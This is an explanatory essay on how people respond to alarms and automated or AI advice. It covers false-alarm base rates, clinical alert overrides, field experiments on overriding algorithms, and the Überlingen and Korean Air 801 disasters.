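An alarm system takes a measurement, such as the predicted distance between two aircraft, and sounds when the measurement crosses a threshold. Dangerous and safe situations can produce the same reading, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Signal detection theory names four possible outcomes. If there is danger, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no danger, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. A more lenient threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, and a stricter one produces fewer of both, so getting more hits without more false alarms requires a better detector.

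The share of alarms that are true also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs. Suppose it occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a system monitors 100,000 cases, including 100 real events. Here is what would happen with two different thresholds:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real events detected | 95% | 80% |
| Share of safe cases with a false alarm | 5% | 0.5% |
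| True alarms | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Missed events | 5 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1.9% (1 in 54) | 13.8% (1 in 7) |

A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to 99,900 safe cases, so the false alarms far outnumber the 95 true ones. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

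*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that the share of alarms that are true is often small, even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

The strict threshold avoids about 4,500 false alarms but misses 15 more events, which is about 300 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If a miss is more than 300 times as bad as a false alarm, as it may well be for a mid-air collision, the lenient threshold looks better. But this comparison assumes that people respond equally well to alarms at either threshold.

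### Responding as often as alarms are true

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

If people in the example above matched in this way and could not tell true alarms from false ones, they would respond to 1.9% of the lenient system's alarms and catch about 2 of the 100 events. With the strict system, they would respond to 13.8% and catch about 11. The strict system would therefore prevent more harm, although it detects fewer events. Bliss's finding may not hold at such low percentages, but the example shows why designers choosing a threshold need to consider how people will respond.

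Matching is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike. Suppose 75% of them are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% of them is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. People should respond to every alarm if the expected harm from ignoring one is greater than the expected harm from a wasted response, and to none otherwise. With the lenient system above, responding is worthwhile if ignoring a real event is more than 53 times as bad as a wasted response. With the strict system, the figure is about 6.

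Matching makes more sense for people who have information the alarm system lacks. A nurse who responds to one alarm in seven may have looked at the patients and picked the right one. Responding occasionally can also show whether a bad system has improved. A low response rate therefore counts as disuse only if people ignore true alarms that they had no good reason to doubt, or that took little effort to check compared with the possible harm.

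### What people do when the alarm is silent

An alarm's silence is also a kind of advice, since it suggests that nothing is wrong. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. This sense of reliance is narrower than the usual one, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name.

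In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they give no reason to doubt the system when it is silent. Misses should reduce only reliance on that silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who did a joystick tracking task while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge failed by leaving its safe range, and the students had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the failures. The researchers told the students what kind of mistake to expect.

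Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. They were even slower than students with no alarm, who took 0.91 seconds to report the failures. Misses did not reduce compliance, and students whose alarm missed some failures responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds.

Although they were slow, students who received false alarms still reported a failure after 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones. They each made about 11 mistakes by following false alarms and about 3 by rejecting true ones, so misuse was more common than disuse.

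False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. The alarm in the false-alarm group never missed a failure, so these students could have concentrated on the joystick until it sounded. Instead, they tracked worse than the students with no alarm. Average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243 in this group and 182 in the group whose alarm missed failures, though chance could explain that difference. It was no higher than 131 in the other two groups.

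Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lead people to see the whole system as error-prone. This would be an example of the low specificity that Lee and See describe. The researchers also consider whether the students were watching the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, but think this unlikely because the students responded so slowly. That explanation is still hard to rule out, because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and preparing for it was reasonable. Each group also had only about eight students.

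### Do professionals stop listening?

The best counter-evidence comes from a study of air traffic controllers. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may get too close. The alerts came from five US facilities, and 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Aircraft at those facilities also did not lose their required separation more often.

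The alarms were about as credible as those in the student experiment, where 56% were true, so their accuracy can't explain the different results. A better explanation is that controllers were already watching the traffic. Wickens and colleagues found that they often responded to a conflict before the alert sounded. Distrusting an alarm does little harm to someone who uses it as a backup, but it could do a lot to someone who depends on it to direct her attention. Still, the study compared only five facilities, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

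Other alarms in air traffic control are much less accurate. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were nuisances. Their estimates depend partly on whether controllers responded, so they may count some true alerts that controllers ignored as nuisances. Nuisance warnings led officials to restrict Guam's altitude warning before a 1997 crash. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system and classified 313 as false. The 2009 results offer little reassurance about such an alarm, because controllers who hear it learn almost nothing about whether there is a conflict.

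### How often clinicians override alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn her that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. She can usually override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in the preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the average override rate is a poor measure of how much good advice they reject.

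An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, gives ranges for different types of alert:

| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Prescribing for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
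| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Many overrides are appropriate because an alert can be correct in general but irrelevant to the patient. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts at one hospital and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who obeyed every alert in this sample would have made about 13 unnecessary prescription changes for each useful one. The percentage for all alerts was probably higher, since the researchers chose these drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts.

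There is also evidence that doctors can be selective about which alerts they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode it 882 of 2,361 times (37%). They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, but only 4% of the others. They seem to have treated earlier use as evidence that the drug was safe, which may have been a mistake in some cases. But they were not dismissing alerts indiscriminately, as people usually mean by "alert fatigue".

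Alert fatigue is a decline in people's responses to alerts, caused by receiving too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of it, and only three reported rates of inappropriate overrides. They propose measuring it as a large and lasting drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A high override rate alone can't show such a drop, because people may have overridden an irrelevant alert just as often on its first day.

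Ray and colleagues also point out that fatigue should produce similar override rates for all types of alert. If doctors inappropriately override one type in particular, they may have misjudged its importance or found it badly designed. In that case, reducing the total number of alerts might help less than making the serious ones clearer.

Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show how the base rate matters. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of a model from Epic Systems, a US health records company, on 227,091 hospital visits. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13–26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, depending on the health system. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2–4% of the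 scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues found a similar gap in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). There were 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they counted each prediction separately. The second figure is closer to what a doctor would experience if every high score produced an alert. The model ran in the background during the study, so the study could not measure whether false alerts annoyed doctors or how often doctors overrode them.

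A sepsis alert with a high rate of false alarms can still be useful, because checking a patient may do little harm compared with treating sepsis late. AONL's *Sepsis alert systems in EDs tied to improved outcomes, study finds*, a news item for nursing leaders, reports a meta-analysis of 22 studies that linked alert systems in emergency departments to 19% fewer deaths. According to the meta-analysis, false alarms could also lead doctors to prescribe too many antibiotics.

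### Adjusting the threshold

A threshold that works in one hospital may be wrong for another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold score of 14 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital therefore needs to test the model on its own patients before choosing a threshold. A better model also reduces false alarms. At the same detection rate, 7–14% of the patients flagged by Epic's original model developed sepsis, about half the share among those flagged by the new model.

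Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts by muting them for a while after each one. Wong's team recommend this and simulated a mute of eight hours. But when Tuttle and colleagues did the same, the model became worse at predicting sepsis. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which suppressed the alert they needed. Muting an alert unless the patient's score rises further might avoid some of this harm, but the study did not test that.

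### Graded alarms

Designers can use two thresholds instead of one. In the earlier example, suppose a red alarm sounds above the strict threshold and an amber alarm sounds between the strict and lenient ones. About 1 in 7 red alarms would be true, and about 1 in 300 amber alarms. The system would still detect 95 of the 100 events, but people would know which alarms deserved an immediate response. With only the lenient threshold, all the alarms would sound alike, and each would have a 1 in 54 chance of being true.

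*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic warnings, called for more research on alarms that state likelihood in this way. Li and Steyvers' dot experiment suggests that people can learn what these likelihood levels mean if they soon find out whether each alarm was true.

Hospitals more often grade alerts by severity. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the level may not explain all of the difference. But only 517 of the 52,146 reminders led to an interception, so the reminders may not have been worth showing.

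### Removing one type of alert

In 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before and after the change. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Staff cancelled 7.4% of the orders that triggered an alert, up from 5.3%.

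The increase in acceptance could come from people paying more attention when there were fewer alerts, or from removing the alerts they were least likely to accept. Among orders with only one alert, staff accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1%) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) afterwards. If they had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones, the figures would look the same without any change in behaviour. Acceptance did not rise for other kinds of alert, staying at 7.7% for duplicate-drug alerts and falling from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

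The change still saved people time. About 22,700 fewer orders triggered an alert, and staff cancelled 365 fewer orders in response to alerts. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how many of those 365 orders would have harmed a patient, which the counts don't measure.

Repairing an alert is sometimes better than removing it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that responded to old diagnoses on a patient's problem list, such as depression, rather than to the reason for admission. Correcting that rule could remove many false alarms while keeping the alert for patients at risk.

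A narrow alert with a clear recommendation can also change what clinicians do. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, an alert about treatment for sinus infections appeared 3,037 times, and clinicians bypassed it 58 times. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Most patients still didn't receive it, so the rate at which clinicians bypass or override an alert doesn't alone show whether their decisions are good.

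Many hospitals rarely make such repairs, if one set of interviews is typical. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, information systems staff and members of the groups that oversee alerts acknowledged that there were too many. But their organisation considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, whether or not clinicians found it helpful or patients did better. It was cautious about adding new alerts but changed or retired few old ones.

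## What does ignoring good advice cost in errors, time and money?

An override rate measures how often people reject a system's advice, but not the errors, lost time and expense that result. Some overrides make the result worse, some improve it and many make no difference, but all of them take time. To measure the losses from disuse, an organisation therefore has to compare what happened after each override with what would have happened without it.

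### Adding up the cost

The cost of overriding a system over some period has four parts:

cost = *W* − *B* + *T* + *I*

*W* is the loss from rejecting advice that was better than what people did instead, and *B* is the loss they avoided by rejecting advice that was worse. *T* is the value of the time they spent redoing the work, and *I* is the cost of the idle system. A company pays for a licence whether or not its staff follow the advice, so the fee counts towards *I* only when the comparison is with never having bought the system.

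Suppose staff at an insurance company override a claims system 2,000 times in a year. Reviewers later find that 1,100 overrides made the result worse, 500 made it better and 400 made no difference. The company made 600 more bad decisions than it would have by following the system. If each override took four minutes, they also took about 133 hours of staff time.

The figure of 600 gives every decision equal weight. If a bad override loses $100 and a good one saves $100, the net loss is $60,000 plus the staff time. But if a good override saves $220, the gains and losses cancel out, because 500 × $220 = 1,100 × $100. Experienced staff may well override mainly when the stakes are highest, so a count of errors can make their judgement look worse than it is.

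It is usually hard to tell which overrides did harm, because nobody sees what would have happened if staff had followed the advice they rejected. Comparing overridden cases with accepted ones doesn't solve this, since people tend to override the unusual cases. The best method is to let people override the advice as usual, but follow it anyway in a random selection of the cases they overrode.

### Overruling a stock system

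*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* reports an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a US retailer of car parts. The retailer's tool forecast demand for each product in each store and flagged products to take off the shelves. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and the tool's recommendations in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

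The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it by more than 23% for products new to the market, but most car parts are not new, so the losses on older products outweighed this gain.

The researchers' explanation is that new products have no sales history for the tool to learn from, while buyers can ask the manufacturers. Manufacturers learn early which parts fail because car dealers handle most repairs under warranty and buy their parts directly from them. The retailer would presumably have done best by letting buyers overrule the tool on new products only. A company that looked only at the average would have stopped buyers from overruling the tool at all and lost the benefit of what they knew.

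### Hiring against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. Staff turnover was expensive because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

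In this study, a manager makes an exception each time she hires an applicant over a better-rated one who goes without a job. Suppose two green applicants and two lower-rated yellow applicants apply for two jobs. If the manager hires one of each, she makes one exception. Hiring both yellows would make four, the most possible, because each would be hired over two greens. The exception rate for hiring one of each is therefore 1 in 4, or 25%. The average rate across about 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

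People hired by managers who made many exceptions to the test's recommendations left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6–7% less time in the job, or about six days for a typical worker. The test also helped less in places where managers often overruled it. Introducing it lengthened employment by about 26% at an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a rate one standard deviation higher.

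The firms did not assign exceptions at random. Hoffman and colleagues also could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as though she had ignored the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant had refused an offer.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over but hired in a later month. Greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that chance could explain. But when managers had hired a red applicant first, the greens they had passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red, and the yellows about 12% longer. Overruling the test's lowest rating therefore seems to have shortened stays the most. Among the six firms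 that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that exceptions brought in faster workers, which might have made up for the higher turnover.

### When human changes improve the result

A later experiment had the opposite result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a spare parts chain that let its merchants change the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. This increased profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The merchants changed an input and the algorithm still calculated how much stock to hold, whereas the buyers in the earlier trial vetoed the final recommendation. That may explain some of the difference, although the two trials also concerned different decisions.

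Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Web Appendix to Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, use a short piece of algebra to show when a person's changes improve a forecast. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the change the merchant makes, so that the error afterwards is ε + η. Its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

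The second term is always positive, so any change adds some noise. The third is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. Their changes reduce the scatter only if this correction is larger than the noise. If the changes are typically as large as the algorithm's errors, the correlation between the two has to be stronger than −0.5. If they are half as large, it has to be stronger than −0.25. Someone with only a little extra information should therefore make small changes, because even a change based on correct information can make the forecast worse if it is too large.

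At this chain, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and their corrections removed 4,130, so they improved the forecasts overall. The fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97% of the profit gained, while automation alone did better in three of the ten margin groups, all in the lower half. Yet among established products, merchants changed forecasts almost as often for those with low margins (79%) as for those with high margins (82%).

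Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found similarly mixed results in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones. A company that found this pattern could ask for a second opinion only on upward adjustments.

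### Radiologists who see the AI's answer

The car parts buyers rejected recommendations outright. Professionals can also waste most of the value of advice by taking some account of it but combining it badly with what they already know. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw some cases with only the image, and others with the addition of an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored them by how well they agreed with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

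The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did. Radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. Seeing the predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

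Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose, for example, that the odds of disease are even before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that raises the odds to four to one, and the AI gives the same odds.

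If the AI responded to something else in the image, the radiologist should multiply her odds of 4 to 1 by the AI's odds of 4 to 1, giving 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of disease. If it responded to the same shadow she did, its output adds no new information, and she should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. If she always treats the AI as independent but gives it half weight, by taking the square root of its odds, she reaches 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%, in both cases. That is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

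Agarwal and colleagues show that the harm comes from radiologists treating the AI's reading and their own as independent. Underweighting the AI's advice alone would not make the AI harmful, because advice given too little weight still moves a person in the right direction. A campaign to make radiologists trust the AI more would address the underweighting but might worsen the mistake of treating the readings as independent.

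The researchers calculated that, given how radiologists actually used the predictions, most cases are best left either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, far more cases would go to them with AI help. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) reports a similar call for separate roles from Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar. Rajpurkar also worked on the experiment, so the call and the experiment are not independent support for the idea.

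### Doctors and patients with a language model

Trials of language models have found similar gaps between what a model can do and what people achieve with it. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

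Bean and colleagues found a larger gap among the general public in a trial with 1,298 people in the UK. The models they tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description of a medical scenario. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources.

Disuse explains only part of these gaps. The researchers gave the models complete, well-organised descriptions, while a worried person may leave out an important symptom. Doctors who had never learned to prompt a model may also have received worse answers than the researchers did. Training people to ask better questions could close some of the gap without changing how much they trust the answers. Both trials used written scenarios and models that are now old, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

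Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI model to check clinicians' notes during visits and warn of possible mistakes. In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda got clinicians to act on the warnings by appointing colleagues to champion the tool and tracking whether clinicians responded. Some of the benefit may come from that effort, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less.

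### Seconds and queues

The cost in time is easiest to measure where people do the same short task many times. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,940 customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Workers could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. They used it in only 21.5% of chats, and 17.9% of these workers never used it.

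Access to the assistant shortened the time it took to identify a problem by 8.2%, or about 3 seconds, and the whole chat by 1.1%, or about 6 seconds. To estimate the effect of using the assistant, Ni and colleagues essentially divided these figures by the increase in use that access produced, about 25 percentage points on an average worker's day. They found that using it cut the time to identify the problem by 32.3% and the length of the chat by 4.2%. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change, so the assistant sped up the service without solving more problems.

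A 4.2% reduction is about 22 seconds, so leaving the assistant unused seems to add about 16 seconds to each chat, or 440 hours per 100,000 chats. But workers handled nearly three chats at once, so the working time lost would be well under half of those hours. The estimate also applies to workers who started using the assistant when they got it, and those who ignored it may have had less to gain.

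Some workers had reason to ignore the assistant. Ni and colleagues divided workers into five groups by their earlier customer ratings. The lowest-rated group used the assistant in 39.3% of chats, and access to it raised their ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. The highest-rated group used it in only 18.3% of chats, yet access lowered their ratings by 0.28 points and brought slightly more customers back with the same problem. These rating changes are surprisingly large compared with the average gain of 0.04 points, so they warrant some caution.

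The best workers used fewer of the assistant's suggestions, so they do not seem to have been following bad ones. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several conversations at once. When the workers used it, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. If Ni and colleagues are right, the workers' low rate of use was not disuse, and urging them to use the assistant more would have made the service worse.

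Small delays can add up to much longer waits where customers or patients queue. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models an online clinic with 50 patients an hour. The clinic needs 5 doctors if they confirm an AI's diagnosis, which takes 5 minutes, and 9 if they make their own, which takes 10. The table applies the model's formulas and assumed values to these two staffing levels and leaves out the cost of making doctors legally liable for errors.

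| | Doctors confirm the AI's diagnosis | Doctors make their own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors on duty | 5 | 9 |
| Average wait | 3.7 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Errors per hour | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hourly cost of errors | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Hourly cost of patients' time | $1,090 | $2,680 |
| Hourly cost of doctors | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Total | $12,090 | $9,480 |

In Xiao's model, patients wait three times as long when doctors work without the AI, even with four more doctors. Working without it still costs less, because Xiao assumes that doctors are right 95% of the time alone and 90% when they confirm the AI's answer. The clinic prefers the AI partly because its doctors bear 40% of the losses from errors. If doctors were right 95% of the time either way, working without the AI would cost about $2,390 more an hour, and refusing it would be disuse.

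A clinic that has already cut its staff can handle few overrides of the AI's advice. In a clinic where 50 patients arrive each hour, five doctors can see 60 an hour if they always confirm the AI's answer. If they make their own diagnosis in one case in ten, the average wait rises from under 4 minutes to roughly 11. If they do so in one case in five, they can see only 50 patients an hour, and the queue keeps growing. The AI may be wrong in some of the cases where doctors would make their own diagnosis, so a manager who plans staffing as if they will never disagree with it pressures them to accept bad advice.

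### The Überlingen collision

Overriding automated advice can also harm people who correctly followed the advice they were given. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with a crew of two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller and kept descending. The 757's crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

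The two systems coordinate their instructions, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. If both crews follow them, the aircraft move apart. If one crew does the opposite, both aircraft climb or both descend, and the crew that obeys reduces the separation that the other crew's manoeuvre would have created. The Tupolev's crew would probably have been safer if the 757's crew had ignored their system too.

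The captain at Mount Salak doubted the warning itself, whereas the Tupolev's crew had a few seconds to choose between two conflicting instructions. German investigators found that the rules for which one to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. Trusting the system more might have saved the crew, but so might a clear rule that its instructions take priority over the controller's. A rule also has an advantage over persuading crews to trust the system, because each crew needs to know what the other will do.

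### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. They still did better on average than people alone, so the result doesn't support taking the AI away.

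The 0.23 doesn't measure disuse either, because a team can lose accuracy by overriding the AI or by following it too often. Suppose people are right 60% of the time, an AI 80%, and people with the AI 75%. The missing 5 points are a net loss from overriding the AI. If people are instead right 80% of the time and the AI 60%, a team that scores 75% has lost 5 points by following the AI too often. Relying more on the AI, which would help the first team, would make the second one worse.

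Vaccaro and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI or people performed better alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce performance, which fits the results from car parts and hiring. Adding the AI tended to help where people were better. MIT Sloan also reports better prospects for joint work on creating content than on making decisions.

People might do better than this if they had a chance to learn, which the feedback after each trial gave them in Li and Steyvers' dot experiment. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies that Vaccaro's team collected, looking at whether participants had feedback or practice. It argues that explanations and confidence scores can help people learn when to rely on an AI, particularly if the person and the AI are good at different kinds of case. The car parts buyers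 were in that position, since they had better information than the tool on new products but worse judgement on old ones. They could have learned this from the trial's results, but not from their ordinary work, because a store that keeps a product never finds out what it would have earned by replacing it.

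## What is lost when an organisation switches a whole system off?

A buyer or doctor who rejects a piece of advice leaves the system available to everyone else, but an organisation that switches it off deprives everyone of the good advice it would have given while the block lasted. The size of that loss depends on how good the advice was and what people can use instead. One of the four blocks below contributed to a crash that killed 228 people, while another had no detectable effect in a study of programmers.

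### Guam's altitude warning

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control on the US island of Guam, installed a minimum safe altitude warning system there in 1990. The system compares an aircraft's current and predicted height with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is too low, the system alerts a controller with a visual signal and an audible alarm, and the controller can then warn the crew. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles (about 100 km) around a radar on the island. Controllers believed many of its alerts were nuisance alarms, which are common wherever real danger is rare.

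In March 1993 the FAA prepared new software that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar. This left the warning working only in a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covered (55² − 54²) / 55² ≈ 3.6% of the original area. Almost all of it was open sea, and it included none of the final approaches to the airport. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to use the ring until someone found a better solution. The change took effect in February 1995, almost two years after the FAA prepared the software.

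The FAA already had a reason to be careful. In 1989 a USAir Boeing 737 struck four cables while approaching Kansas City, in an area where the same kind of warning was suppressed to reduce false alerts. The NTSB then urged the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. In October 1993 the FAA replied that it had changed its guidance accordingly. In January 1994 the NTSB closed the matter, and the FAA delivered the new software to Guam.

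On the night of 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, approached Guam in rain. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway at the right angle was out of service, and the captain descended too early. The aircraft hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Investigators later ran a simulation with the warning's original settings. It produced a visual and audible alert 64 seconds before impact, 57 seconds before the first officer told the captain to abandon the landing.

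According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the captain had not briefed or flown the approach properly and the first officer and flight engineer had not monitored him effectively. The NTSB listed the suppressed warning as a contributing factor, along with the FAA's poor management of the warning system, the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training. A later FAA summary, *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468*, attributes the suppression to "reliability concerns" and does not list the poor management as a contributing factor.

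The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for the warning to reach the crew and for them to respond. The alarm would have sounded at the approach control centre, but the crew was by then talking to the airport tower, which had no working radar display. The approach controller would have had to call the tower, and the tower would then have had to call the crew.

That conclusion assumes that the controller would have taken the alarm seriously. He had stopped watching the flight after handing it over, and a second radar system, which gave only visual warnings, displayed its warning six seconds before the crash, too late to help. An audible alarm might have reached him even though he wasn't looking, but a controller used to nuisance alarms might have hesitated. Suppressing the warning therefore deprived the crew of a good chance of surviving, though not a certain one.

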